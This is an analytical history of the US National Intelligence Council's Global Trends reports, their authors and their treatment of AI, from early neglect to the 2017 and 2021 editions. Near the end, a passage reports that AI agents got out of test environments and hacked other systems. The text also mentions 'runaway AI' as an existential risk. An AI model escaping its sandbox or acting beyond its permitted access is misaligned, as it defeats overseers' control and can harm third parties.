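# The leaders of the US Strategic Futures Group and how their Global Trends reports treated AI

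## Who led the reports and how they were made

Global Trends was a series of public reports on the future of world politics. The US National Intelligence Council (NIC), a body of senior analysts that writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, published seven of them between 1997 and 2021, most of them looking 15 to 20 years ahead. From 2005 the council had a separate unit for long-range work, at first called the Long Range Analysis Unit and later the Strategic Futures Group (SFG). Artificial intelligence (AI) was a minor topic in the early editions, but the last two treated it as a source of national power and of danger. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), the official who heads the US intelligence community, ordered the group eliminated.

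### The council and its public report

The NIC dates from 1979. The DNI's office (ODNI) houses the council and, on its *National Intelligence Council* page, describes it as a bridge between the intelligence agencies and policymakers. Its National Intelligence Officers, each responsible for a region or a subject, coordinate the views of all the agencies in documents such as National Intelligence Estimates. Most of their writing is classified. Before the post of DNI existed, the council answered to the Director of Central Intelligence. In *Looking over the Horizon*, Hutchings (2004), then its chair, called it "the government's foreign policy think tank".

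It is odd for an intelligence council to make an unclassified report its flagship. Gregory Treverton, who chaired the National Intelligence Council for the sixth edition of *Global Trends* (2017), explained in his introductory letter that secrets help very little with anything more than a year or two away. A spy may learn what a government plans for next spring, but no government has secret knowledge of what will happen in 2035. Keeping the report unclassified also let the council show drafts to professors, business people and foreigners who held no clearance.

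The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* reports were meant for new administrations. In the foreword to the 2021 edition, the SFG said it wanted to give policymakers a framework early in each term, while they were writing their national security strategy. John Gannon, the council's chair in 2000, said more bluntly in *Global Trends 2015* (2000) that he wanted officials to think "beyond their inboxes". The council timed the releases loosely to fit this aim. It released the sixth edition on 9 January 2017, between the election and the inauguration, as it announced on the *Global Trends* (2017) project blog. World Politics Review's *The U.S. Intelligence Community's Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures* dates the seventh to 8 April 2021, eleven weeks after the new president took office.

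| Published | Title | Target year | NIC chair | Lead author or director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Global Trends 2010 | 2010 | Richard Cooper | Barry Lowenkron, principal drafter |
| 2000 | Global Trends 2015: A Dialogue About the Future With Nongovernment Experts | 2015 | John Gannon | Enid Schoettle, a principal drafter and coordinator; no sole lead author on record |
| 2004 | Mapping the Global Future (Global Trends 2020) | 2020 | Robert Hutchings | Mathew Burrows, principal drafter |
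| 2008 | Global Trends 2025: A Transformed World | 2025 | Thomas Fingar | Mathew Burrows, principal drafter |
| 2012 | Global Trends 2030: Alternative Worlds | 2030 | Christopher Kojm | Mathew Burrows, principal drafter |
| 2017 | Global Trends: Paradox of Progress | None in the title; ODNI later listed it as 2035 | Gregory Treverton | Suzanne Fry, SFG director; no sole lead author on record |
| 2021 | Global Trends 2040: A More Contested World | 2040 | None named in the foreword, which the SFG signed | Maria Langan-Riekhof, SFG director and lead author |

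The first two editions came before the long-range unit. Lowenkron, who ran the council's Analytic Group, drafted the first report from a series of conferences that the council held with the Institute for National Strategic Studies in the autumn of 1996. According to the scope note in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2010* (1997), the report had a limited circulation in February 1997 and reached the public only in November, after interest in it had persisted. Schoettle, Gannon's special adviser, helped draft the second edition, and every National Intelligence Officer contributed sections to it.

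### Burrows, Fry and Langan-Riekhof

Mathew Burrows shaped the series more than anyone else. He earned a doctorate in European history at Cambridge and joined the CIA in 1986 as an analyst of Western Europe. Around 2000 he worked for Richard Holbrooke, the ambassador to the United Nations, and then for the Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill. He spent his last ten years in government at the NIC and retired in 2013. Lawfare's *Mathew J. Burrows* credits him as principal author of the 2004, 2008 and 2012 Global Trends reports.

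Burrows held a different job each time. An undated World Economic Forum profile gives the dates. When the 2004 edition appeared, he was director of the Analysis and Production Staff, the office that guides all NIC products from first draft to distribution. He set up the long-range unit in 2005. By the 2008 edition he had become Counselor, which Stimson Center's *Mathew Burrows* describes as the number three position in the council, and he probably still ran the unit too. In his letter in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* (2008), Fingar thanks him above all other contributors. In 2012 Burrows was Counselor and once again director of the production staff, while Casimir Yost directed the SFG. The World Economic Forum profile still lists Burrows as directing the unit after 2010, apparently because nobody updated that line. So the principal drafter of the 2012 report did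 not head the group whose name later became attached to the series. Burrows went on to the Atlantic Council and the Stimson Center, two Washington think tanks, and died in October 2026.

The two jobs came closer together under Suzanne Fry. She had a doctorate in politics from New York University, and before joining the NIC she led the Political Instability Task Force, a government-funded project that builds statistical models of state failure and civil war. As SFG director, according to Keough School's *Suzanne Fry*, she was responsible for global issues, long-range analysis and Global Trends. Treverton wrote that her group did the "heavy lifting" on the 2017 edition, and he named twelve other members of her team. Dozens of deputy officers from the rest of the council also helped.

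Maria Langan-Riekhof had been a Middle East analyst at the CIA. ThinkND's *Meet the Speaker* (2023) reports that she had worked in intelligence for more than 29 years, including a period as chief of the CIA's Red Cell, a unit created after the September 2001 attacks to challenge the agency's assumptions. She also founded the CIA's Strategic Insight Group and spent 2016–17 at the Brookings Institution. She directed the SFG for the 2021 edition, and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which hosted an event on the report, called her the report's lead author. She was vice chair of the NIC from 2023 until 2025. No public source names her successor at the SFG.

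### How the SFG made the 2021 edition

The council consulted more widely with each edition. Fingar wrote in 2008 that the first had relied mainly on expertise inside the intelligence community, although journalists, academics and business people also attended the 1996 conferences. For the second edition, the council brought in more outsiders, most of them American citizens. For the third it held six seminars on five continents, and for the fourth it circulated drafts over the internet. Fry's team started two years ahead by listing the assumptions underlying US foreign policy, visited more than 35 countries and heard from over 2,500 people.

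The 2021 edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, is the best documented. Langan-Riekhof's group first reviewed earlier editions for lessons, then spent about three years on research. This included conversations with high school students in Washington, civil society groups in Africa, business leaders in Asia and environmental groups in South America. The State Department's intelligence bureau hosted dozens of workshops with outside experts. John Ikenberry, a Princeton scholar of international relations, led another set jointly with the SFG, and the report's acknowledgements list 38 other scholars with him, including John Mearsheimer and Robert Jervis.

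The SFG also commissioned fourteen organisations, from the RAND Corporation to Oxford Economics, to research and assess particular trends or help develop scenarios. Sumit Ganguly of Indiana University assembled 17 regional specialists, who wrote outlooks for the next five and the next twenty years. One of the fourteen organisations was the Pardee Center at the University of Denver, which houses a computer model called International Futures. The 2008 edition includes an example of the model's output, a score for each country's national power calculated from a weighted index of economic output, defence spending, population and technology. Such a score is useful for comparing China with India in 2025, but it depends on the weights and on the assumption that power will still consist of the same four components.

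The SFG used exercises for questions it could not answer by extrapolation. The contractors SAIC, Leidos and Centra Technologies supported conferences and organized simulations and workshops on what the drafters called key uncertainties. Terree Haidet led the development of the scenarios, each a detailed description of one possible future.

The finished report follows the same order, from more certain to less certain. The first part covers demographics, environment, economics and technology, which the SFG called structural forces. The second part describes how those forces interact with human choices within societies, within states and between states. The SFG warned of greater uncertainty in this part because people's choices vary. The third part combines several key uncertainties with the earlier material to form five scenarios for 2040. One describes a revival of the democracies, and another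 describes food shortages, warming oceans and mass unrest.

Officials across the government read drafts and in some cases wrote passages, and the acknowledgements name 26 scholars and other experts who commented on early versions or supplied material. One of them, Jason Matheny, had directed the intelligence community's advanced research agency and then founded a Georgetown University centre on security and emerging technology. James Manyika, then at the McKinsey Global Institute and well known for studies of automation, is listed among those who wrote papers, organised workshops or gave talks. Specialists in international relations far outnumber technologists on these lists, and no AI laboratory is among the named organisations. The council says the lists are incomplete, and they do not show whose advice the drafters took.

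### Whose view it was

The SFG wrote in 2021 that Global Trends gave the NIC's own perspective, not the official view of the intelligence community or US policy. Treverton had written the same in 2017. A National Intelligence Estimate, by contrast, states the agencies' coordinated judgment and notes any dissents. The distinction was less clear in the 2000 edition of Global Trends, because the National Foreign Intelligence Board, which included the heads of the agencies, approved it for publication, although Gannon added that the conclusions were the NIC's responsibility.

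The SFG also said it did not give policy advice, but this claim is less clear-cut. Fingar told readers in 2008 that if they disliked where events were heading, they would have to adopt policies to change course, though he recommended no particular policy. But describing one future as a catastrophe and another as a renaissance hints fairly strongly at which one policymakers should pursue.

### Why the scenarios are hard to score

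Judging how good these reports were involves scoring their accuracy, and the standard measure for ordinary forecasts is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster stated, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not: (*p* − *o*)². Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Averaging the scores over many questions separates good forecasters from lucky ones.

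The 2021 report assigns no probabilities to its five scenarios. The scenarios can overlap and don't cover every possibility, since the real 2040 could contain pieces of three of them or resemble none. Each scenario also combines many claims. If one consisted of ten independent developments, each 80 percent likely, the chance of all ten happening would be 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. A scenario can therefore rest on sensible judgments throughout and still be unlikely to come true as written.

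Defenders of the method would answer that this complaint misses the point. "The goal is not to predict the future," Langan-Riekhof said at the USIP event; it was to help policymakers prepare for several futures. On that view, a scenario succeeds if it leads an official to notice a weakness in a plan. This is a fair test, but hardly anyone outside government can apply it. Fingar offered only anecdotal evidence that the work had influenced participants from outside government. Success is also hard to judge because a warning that prevents a bad outcome then looks like a mistake, a point Fingar came close to making himself.

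In the first edition, in 1997, the NIC chose to present the most likely outcomes rather than alternative scenarios, so readers can check its forecasts against events. It gave this up when it turned to scenarios with no odds attached, which cannot be proved wrong in the same way. The NIC expected East Asia to supply many of the economic winners and named Indonesia as an example of a new centre of economic power. When it reissued the report that November, it added that events during 1997 had supported its judgments. By then the Asian financial crisis had been under way for four months, and in 1998 Indonesia's economy shrank by about 13 percent. To its credit, the NIC listed the crisis in its 2000 edition among the things it had failed to foresee.

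Treverton's team dropped the target year from the title of the 2017 edition because they thought it conveyed "a false precision". They were being honest about what analysts can know, but a forecast's date matters as much as its odds, because without a date the forecast could always come true later.

The parts of each report outside the scenarios are easier to judge, because they state trends plainly, often with a year attached. The 2000 report, for instance, put world population in 2015 at 7.2 billion, and the true figure was about 7.4 billion. It expressed fairly high confidence about population and natural resources but counted science and technology among the more speculative subjects, because the outcome depended on what societies and governments would decide. By 2021 the SFG had instead grouped technology, including AI, with demographics as a structural force, one of the things that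 the National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* page called "somewhat knowable or forecastable with data".

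## What the reports of 1997 to 2012 said about computing, robots and AI

When the first Global Trends reports discussed technology, they focused on communications, weapons and biology. *Global Trends 2010*, from 1997, does not mention artificial intelligence, robots or automation. The science and technology section of the 2000 edition doesn't either, although the National Intelligence Council gave the subject far more space than it had in 1997. Page 58 of that edition mentions unmanned aircraft as one means of delivering chemical or biological weapons.

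Leaving out AI counts as a failure only if AI had become important by the year the report was about. In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess, and in 2010, the target year of the first edition, AI still had next to no bearing on relations between states. By 2015, the target year of the second edition, it had a little. By 2020, the target year of the third, the United States and China both had national AI strategies, so the omission gets steadily harder to excuse in the reports from 2004 onward.

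### Technology and state power in 1997 and 2000

The council thought that technology would make the United States stronger and most governments weaker. In 1997 it expected that no other power would match American battlefield technology before 2010, mainly because of precision-guided weapons and computing. It warned that adversaries would respond with terrorism or chemical and biological weapons, against which this advantage would be of limited use. It also expected cheap communications to make it harder for governments everywhere to control what their citizens knew.

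Three years later the council reported that most experts considered the revolution in information technology the most significant global transformation since the Industrial Revolution. It expected computing, biotechnology, materials science and nanotechnology to merge and produce a burst of innovation. It also called what it did not know about the scientific revolution "staggering".

The most useful passage on technology and power is in a box on arms spending. The council observed that civilian technology was already driving military technology in many countries, so the advantage would go to states that had a strong commercial technology sector and could connect it to their defence industry. Elsewhere it noted that the American companies on which the country's technological lead depended would put profits ahead of foreign policy. Although neither remark was about AI, both apply to it rather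 well, because private companies later built the leading AI systems and governments had to work out how to get access to them.

The treatment of labour looks weaker today. The council calculated that Europe and Japan would need more than 110 million new workers by 2015 to keep the ratio of workers to dependants unchanged. The options it listed for Japan were bringing overseas Japanese home, employing more women and investing elsewhere in Asia. It did not include machines that might do some of the work, even though Japan was then the world's leading user of industrial robots.

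The council correctly expected China to lead the developing world in using information technology by 2015. It was wrong to say that Beijing's capacity to control or shape the content of information was "likely to be sharply reduced". By 2015 China was blocking Google, Facebook and Twitter and running the most elaborate system of online censorship in the world. The council had considered how computers help citizens get around a government, but it gave little thought to how they help a government read and filter what its citizens write, which AI later made cheaper.

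### The 2004 edition and a list at the NSA

For the third edition, the council sponsored a RAND study of the technologies that might matter most by 2020. The study covered biotechnology, nanotechnology, materials and information technology, and the researchers compared countries' scientific capabilities and the barriers they faced. In the edition, Burrows and his colleagues expected these four fields to converge, which they thought could strengthen China and India. They thought the United States would probably keep its overall lead but lose ground to Asia in some sectors.

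They were right to expect a technological challenge from China. Although AI was one of the main fields in which China and the United States were competing by 2020, it was not listed separately among the four. A reader could count it as part of information technology, but would have learned nothing about AI by doing so.

AI did appear on another list that year. In December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, announced a report on the world of 2020 in its staff newsletter. NSA's *World of 2020 Report Hot Off the Press* (2004) lists six technologies, starting with AI under the heading "Waiting for HAL", after the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Staff could find the full report by typing "NIC2020" into their browsers, which suggests some connection with the council's own 2020 project, though the newsletter is weak evidence of what the connection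 was. People in the intelligence agencies were at least thinking about AI on this time scale while Burrows was drafting.

### Six technologies for 2025

Robots came into the series through a contractor's study. To prepare for the 2008 edition, the National Intelligence Council asked SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, a firm that tracked emerging technologies, to identify six civil technologies that could change American power by 2025. The resulting study, the council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), carried a notice that its views were not official. The council listed it on the project's website beside a set of global scenarios and a conference on the security environment of 2025.

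The consultants called a technology disruptive if it could noticeably strengthen or weaken one of four elements of national power, even temporarily. The four were geopolitical, military and economic power and social cohesion. Analysts in California and England started from 102 candidates. They grouped them into clusters, described the disruption each might cause, screened them against the council's criteria and kept these six:

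- biogerontechnology, the attempt to slow ageing itself
- energy storage materials
- biofuels and bio-based chemicals
- clean coal
- service robotics, meaning robots that work outside factories
- the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects connected to the internet

AI is not one of the six, but the chapter on service robotics discusses it. The consultants thought that the sensors, motors, power systems and software platforms for disruptive robots either existed already or would exist by 2025, but that "truly intelligent robots" were unlikely by then because AI would not be good enough. Robotics would therefore probably not transform geopolitics "unless a massive advance in AI technologies occurs". So the analysts probably left AI out of the final six because they expected it to arrive too late.

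They did work through what might happen if they were wrong. Their four scenarios for robotics came from crossing two uncertainties:

| | Weak technical progress | Strong technical progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak interest and funding** | Niche Products | Lost Patience |
| **Strong interest and funding** | Quasi-Autonomy | Autonomous World |

The consultants named AI as the key difference along the technical axis. In the Lost Patience scenario, AI improves too late to keep investors interested, and the advances go into cars and consumer electronics. In Quasi-Autonomy, robots stay simple but sell well in the home, and driver assistance becomes almost universal. In Autonomous World, researchers make a breakthrough in robot intelligence. Robots look after many of Japan's elderly, autonomous vehicles are commonplace, and by 2020 even a simple leisure robot can help tidy the house.

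Autonomous World has the study's fullest account of what could go wrong with intelligent machines. Robots take skilled manufacturing jobs and unemployment rises. Fully automated factories in Japan and the United States slow the growth of Chinese manufacturing until the region fears economic collapse. Security robots and small drones cause social tension in some countries, and obesity gets worse. These dangers all come from robots that work as intended, and the consultants did not consider machines that pursue aims their owners never gave them or that their owners cannot switch off.

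The chapter on the Internet of Things comes closer to a present-day worry about AI. The consultants thought that by 2025 food packages, furniture and paper documents might have internet connections. They wrote that combining data from all these sensors could deter crime but might also violate the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. They did not discuss in detail the software that would analyze the data.

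### How the robot forecasts turned out

The study's consultants wrote that the world market for non-industrial robots could reach $15 billion by 2015. Sales that year were roughly half that. They also thought terrorists might be using unmanned systems by 2025, because simple commercial platforms would be easy to buy. By early 2017 Islamic State was modifying hobby drones, which were easy to buy as the consultants had expected, and using them to drop grenades on Iraqi troops in Mosul.

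They were also right that robots would affect military power more than any other element of power. They expected armed forces to have unmanned systems with much greater autonomy by 2025, and in the war in Ukraine both sides have used drones that can complete the final approach to a target without a pilot. Their claim that the United States would probably remain the world leader in the field looks doubtful. By 2025 Russia and Ukraine were each building drones by the million, and China made most of the world's small civilian ones.

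In Niche Products, the American company iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, faces so much Chinese competition that it sells its home robot business in 2015. The consultants offered this as an illustration, not a forecast. The real iRobot sold its military business instead, in 2016, and kept the vacuum cleaners. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after years of losing ground to Chinese rivals, and its Chinese contract manufacturer took it over. The consultants were right that Chinese competition would cost iRobot the business, but their date was a decade too early. They were also wrong about the effect of industrial automation, which Autonomous World showed undermining Chinese industry. By 2024 China was installing more than half of the world's new factory robots, so automation had strengthened its industry.

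The central forecast, that AI would hold robots back until 2025, was broadly correct. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) describes AI as having significant potential to advance complex robots, at a speed that will depend on high-quality training data and an understanding of the physical world. It also describes humanoid robots as showing promise for specialised jobs in industry and healthcare. AI has advanced considerably further than the consultants expected, but robots are still a long way from being able to take over the housework.

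The forecast was correct about robots but missed what happened to AI. The consultants treated AI as a component and judged it by what it did for the machine around it. By 2025 AI systems were writing computer code, translating and holding conversations for enormous numbers of people, without a body. The "massive advance" came while robotics lagged behind. A reader would have watched the wrong industry by following the study's signposts, which included investment in robotics, new Chinese robots and the moment when a toy robot could fetch an object.

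### Automation in the 2012 edition

For the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030*, Burrows and his colleagues consulted more technologists than before. They talked to scientists at NASA and at the Sandia and Oak Ridge national laboratories, and to entrepreneurs and consultants in Silicon Valley and Santa Fe. They also gave disruptive technologies their own section, divided into information, automation and manufacturing, resources, and health.

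Global Trends 2030 treats automation mainly as an economic force. It forecasts that robots and 3D printing will raise productivity in rich countries, ease labour shortages and weaken the case for moving factories abroad. As outsourcing had done, they could also make more low-skilled and semi-skilled factory workers redundant and widen inequality. The report forecasts that Asian manufacturers will become more competitive too, which was a better guess than the 2008 consultants' story of automation ruining Chinese industry. It also says that self-driving cars might reduce congestion and road deaths.

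Under a separate heading on data processing, *Global Trends 2030* said that storage and computing power were becoming almost free and that governments and companies would be able to analyse huge quantities of data. It warned that citizens who feared a surveillance state might press their governments to restrict or dismantle such systems. By 2012 the series covered both job loss from robots and loss of privacy from data processing, and it treated both technologies as useful to the countries that had them.

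Global Trends 2030 covered cheap computing and huge quantities of data close to its entries on robots and self-driving cars, but it did not connect them. Modern AI systems use cheap computing to learn from huge quantities of data, and the results can then run a robot or a car. In the autumn of 2012, a neural network (a program that learns from examples) won a well-known image recognition contest by a wide margin, which persuaded much of the field to change its methods. The council released its report that December, and nobody could reasonably have expected the drafters to see what the contest meant.

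The report lists eight "black swans", the unlikely events that would do most to upset its forecasts. They include a severe pandemic, the collapse of the European Union and a solar storm, but not machines as capable as people. This omission is harder to excuse, because such lists are meant for possibilities that most experts doubt, writers had discussed this one for decades, and a single sentence would have covered it.

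Some readers, particularly overseas, had criticised earlier editions for saying too little about the American role in the world. The council responded in 2012 with a chapter on the subject and printed international experts' reactions to the first draft in a box near the front.

### Burrows on AI after government

Burrows addressed AI directly after he left the council. In *Smart Partnerships amid Great Power Competition* (2021), a report for the Atlantic Council, he and Julian Mueller-Kaler drew on discussions with experts in several regions about AI, data and China. They worried that the world's technology might split into American and Chinese blocs, and looked for areas where countries could still cooperate. The report includes scenarios of where a world run on AI might be heading, which none of his three editions of Global Trends had attempted.

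At the Stimson Center he continued to publish yearly lists of global risks with Robert Manning, who had served in the SFG, and he was still doing so in 2026, the year he died.

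## How the 2017 and 2021 reports made AI a source of power and risk

In March 2016, a Google DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of Go, a board game that had long been too hard for computers. After that, a report on the next twenty years could hardly leave AI out. Suzanne Fry's team at the SFG included it in the trends, the five-year outlook and two of the three scenarios of *Paradox of Progress*, the sixth edition, which the council published in January 2017.

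### Work, war and ethics in 2017

Most of what Fry's team wrote about AI concerned jobs. In 2012 the National Intelligence Council had expected automation to displace factory workers. Now it warned that AI and automation threatened "vast swaths of current jobs" at every level of society, including white-collar services. Fry's team also wrote that if machines replaced workers and held down wages, personal income tax revenue would grow more slowly than the economy, or even shrink, and governments might turn to value-added taxes.

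Automation was also closing poor countries' usual route out of poverty, which was factory work for unskilled workers. About 850 million people would reach working age between 2015 and 2035, most of them in South Asia and Africa. So AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, as well as the gap between rich and poor people within each country.

An annex, the National Intelligence Council's *Key Global Trends* (2017), said that rich countries with stagnant or shrinking populations would have to use technology to minimise their need for new workers, an option missing from the council's list for Japan in 2000. This is compatible with seeing automation as a threat, because a machine that threatens workers where jobs are scarce can help a country that is short of workers. Fry's team suggested conventional remedies: continuing education, something like Germany's apprenticeship system,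 and tax incentives or wage subsidies for employers who took part.

On war, the team wrote more about robotic and unmanned weapons than about AI itself. The National Intelligence Council concluded that these weapons lower the threshold for starting a conflict because an attacker who uses them puts fewer of its own people at risk.

The boldest claim about AI is in a bullet point on standards, where the council wrote that without regulation AI was "likely to be inherently dangerous to humans", even if it was less capable than the human intellect. Under the intelligence community's analytic tradecraft standards, "likely" means a chance of roughly 55 to 80 percent, though Fry's team may have used the word more loosely. The team also called existential risks from AI, synthetic biology and genome editing "real", but gave no argument for either claim. They better explained why regulation would come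 late, which was that they expected technology to outpace the bodies that write the rules. They also expected the countries with the best technology to end up setting standards and ethical limits for everyone else, so technical leadership would bring power over the rules too.

### AI in Islands, Orbits and Communities

In the Islands scenario, an economist looks back on the twenty years since the 2008 financial crisis. AI and automation have disrupted more industries than economists expected, and displaced workers have gained enough political power to make some governments abandon trade agreements. Later, firms find that people and machines together often do better than machines alone, which helps reverse the job losses. AI also makes basic medicine cheaper.

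Orbits is written as a national security adviser's memoir from 2032. Four years earlier, India and Pakistan had mobilised after explosions in New Delhi, and cyberattacks had left both sides unsure what was happening. AI systems advising the military commanders then misinterpreted signals meant to deter as signs of aggression. The crisis ended in the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In the story, the software performs its assigned task badly in conditions it has not met before, and frightened people act on the result, but nobody loses control of a machine. This is a far more useful warning about AI than the bullet point, because an official could check whether a command system had the same weakness.

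A Canadian mayor narrates the story Communities from 2035, after power has shifted from national governments towards cities, companies and networks of like-minded people. Fry's team did not mention AI in the story, though some governments in it use "advanced information technologies" to find and silence dissidents.

### How the 2021 report defined AI

Maria Langan-Riekhof's group gave AI its own section in the technology chapter of the 2021 edition. The twelve-page chapter is also available separately as the National Intelligence Council's *Technology*. The group chose AI, biotechnology, and materials and manufacturing as its three main subjects after consulting technology leaders.

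*Global Trends 2040*, the 2021 report, defined AI as cognition and creative problem solving by machines. The definition ranged from narrow AI, which solves specific problems, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that "may match or exceed" a human being's understanding and learning capacity. An AGI that matches people could replace them at work, and one that exceeds them could do things nobody can check.

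The graphic plots machine intelligence against time, from 1970 to 2060. Its examples of narrow AI are aircraft autopilots, antilock brakes, email spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles, each of which performs one specific task. AGI appears separately, with a note that its emergence and capability are unclear, and there is nothing between the two. Yet nine months before the report came out, the American company OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that fit neither category. It was not AGI, but it could translate, summarise and write simple computer code without separate training for each.

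### Jobs, data and surveillance in 2021

The National Intelligence Council expected AI to transform almost all industries, creating some kinds of job and eliminating others. Its economics chapter cited a World Economic Forum estimate that automation would create 97 million jobs and displace 85 million by 2025, based largely on a survey of employers' plans. Judging from past waves of technology, the council thought new jobs would probably outnumber lost ones over the next twenty years. For the same amount of automation, it expected more disruption in countries with growing workforces than in countries with older populations. A press summary, Global Village Space's *US predictions for 2040 are alarming*, also says AI and automation will eliminate 9 percent of the world's jobs by 2040 and transform a third. It names no source for this, though economists writing for the OECD had estimated in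 2016 that 9 percent of jobs in rich countries were highly automatable.

In the technology chapter's next passage, "Data Will Be King", Langan-Riekhof's group argued that AI would need enormous quantities of data, giving an advantage to the companies and countries already collecting it. The group wrote that existing public cameras would become part of cities where AI monitored people and vehicles, and that authoritarian governments would probably use the data to watch and even control their populations. Privacy and anonymity might "effectively disappear". The council had expected in 2000 that Beijing's control over information would shrink, and it had now more or less reversed that view, with good reason.

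The National Intelligence Council warned that companies and other organisations could use deep fakes, which are realistic but fabricated video or audio, to push a particular narrative. It thought synthetic media might destabilise societies far more than existing disinformation does. One of the chapter's few claims with an early date is an outside estimate that 64 billion objects would be connected to the internet by 2025. Industry counts for that year were roughly 20 billion, so the estimate was about three times too high, though such counts depend on what one calls an object.

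### Weapons and the contest with China

The National Intelligence Council devoted two sentences of the technology chapter to weapons. It expected countries that built AI into their armed forces to gain strong advantages, and others to develop ways to confuse it. Elsewhere it added that AI in warfare raised the risk of unintended escalation. *The Future of the Battlefield*, a companion paper by the council's SFG, gives the reasoning that the report leaves out.

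The SFG argued there that victory would depend less on firepower than on collecting, analysing and sharing information faster than the enemy. Cheap sensors and AI would favour the side searching over the side hiding, and even submarines might become easier to find. By 2040 some countries might field weapons that chose and attacked targets without a human decision. The SFG also said these weapons could fail, because AI does well at clearly bounded tasks but goes wrong when the input is confusing, as it is in battle. An autonomous weapon that misread its surroundings, a danger also raised in Orbits, might shut down, wander off or start firing on its own side.

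The National Intelligence Council presented technology as a tool of national power in which the United States had long led. It expected countries to compete harder for skilled people, know-how and customers, which could put new countries in the lead during the 2030s. It connected this competition with the rise of China. State-led economies might be better at concentrating resources, including data, while open economies benefited from more creativity and competition. Countries that could afford to adopt AI early would gain disproportionately. In the introduction to the full report, the council also described productivity gains from AI as a possible source of power, because they could help governments afford more services, reduce their debt and pay some of the costs of an ageing population.

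### The passage on "runaway AI"

The technology chapter ends, on page 65, with a four-sentence paragraph on existential risks, which the National Intelligence Council described as threats that could damage life on a global scale. The council wrote: "Anthropomorphic risks include runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons, or nuclear war." It presumably meant "anthropogenic", or caused by people. The chapter does not mention runaway AI anywhere else, or explain what the term means or how it could happen.

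The 2021 report gave a rough likelihood, calling all four "low-probability, high-impact events" that are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for. It attached no number, and a label that covers both nuclear war and nanotechnology weapons cannot be very informative. In 2017 Fry's team had called unregulated AI likely to be dangerous. In 2021 the council wrote much more about AI but sounded less worried about this danger, and it did not explain the change.

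Loss of control over AI looks less remote now. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents came nowhere near damaging life on a global scale, but they suggest that smaller losses of control deserved a paragraph in the 2021 report.

### AI in the five scenarios for 2040

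The National Intelligence Council summarised its five scenarios at the front of the 2021 report. Technology plays a different part in each.

| Scenario | Part played by technology in the summary |
|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | Partnerships between governments and companies in the United States and other democracies bring rapid advances that raise incomes. Social controls have stifled innovation in China and Russia. |
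| A World Adrift | None. China gains influence while slow growth and political paralysis trouble the West. |
| Competitive Coexistence | The United States and China trade heavily and compete for technological dominance. Innovation helps to keep global problems manageable. |
| Separate Silos | Rival blocs keep information inside their own networks and rebuild their supply chains. |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | After a worldwide food catastrophe, richer countries transfer advanced energy technology to poorer ones. |

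None of the summaries mentions AI by name, so readers have to infer its role. In Renaissance of Democracies, it would be one of the technologies that make open societies richer and stronger. In Competitive Coexistence, it would be one of the main things rivals compete for, and in Separate Silos, each bloc would presumably want its own AI. AI makes little difference to the other two scenarios. No summary describes a world in which machines rival people or AI progress stalls.

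This follows from the SFG's decision to count technology as a structural force. The SFG used structural forces as the background to every scenario, and most of the differences between scenarios came from politics. That makes sense for demographics, since most of the adults of 2040 were already alive in 2021. But the SFG described the arrival of AGI as unclear in its own graphic, and it is hard to think of an uncertainty that would change 2040 more, so the scenarios should have differed on it.

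### Four claims against the evidence of 2025 and 2026

The National Intelligence Council can answer any assessment of its accuracy by saying that it was exploring possibilities and not offering "a specific prediction". It also admitted that this approach can miss things. Earlier editions had included scenarios with a pandemic, but the council had lacked a full picture of how disruptive one could be. The defence is fair for the scenarios but weaker for the technology chapter, because the SFG wrote in its foreword that it could project the structural forces "with a reasonable degree of confidence".

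The council gave no date for progress towards AGI, so its claim is too vague to judge, but its wider account of AI underestimated how fast the technology would advance. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5 percent of them. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its newest model. A single system that can do about two-fifths of such varied work is far more capable than a single-purpose tool such as a spam filter.

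AI is still not clearly AGI as the council defined it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got at least 96 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants. The council's scale from narrow to general did not fit well with a system that can do a professional's job but sometimes misreads a simple picture.

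Nobody can check the forecast's job figures for 2025, because no statistical office counts the jobs that automation creates, but mass unemployment has not arrived. *No Widespread Displacement...*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found a larger fall in permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations but no discernible fall in total headcount. These findings are consistent with the council's view that jobs would both appear and disappear, but almost any other result would be too. Fry's 2017 warning about white-collar work now looks more perceptive.

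The council correctly predicted that AI would be central to the rivalry between the United States and China, though this was a safe forecast in 2021. It did not predict who would lead, and that is still undecided. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models are American, while the best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese and some months behind. These Chinese models have spread much as the council expected spin-off technologies to spread, even inside the United States. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), two congressional committee chairmen named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using them.

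The council misjudged the means of competition. It gave data its own heading but mentioned computing only in passing, and it thought complex supply chains could stop a country from using technology unilaterally. In October 2022 the United States used its position in one such supply chain to cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. But it needed Dutch and Japanese help to restrict the machines that make the chips, so the council was partly right about the limits of acting alone.

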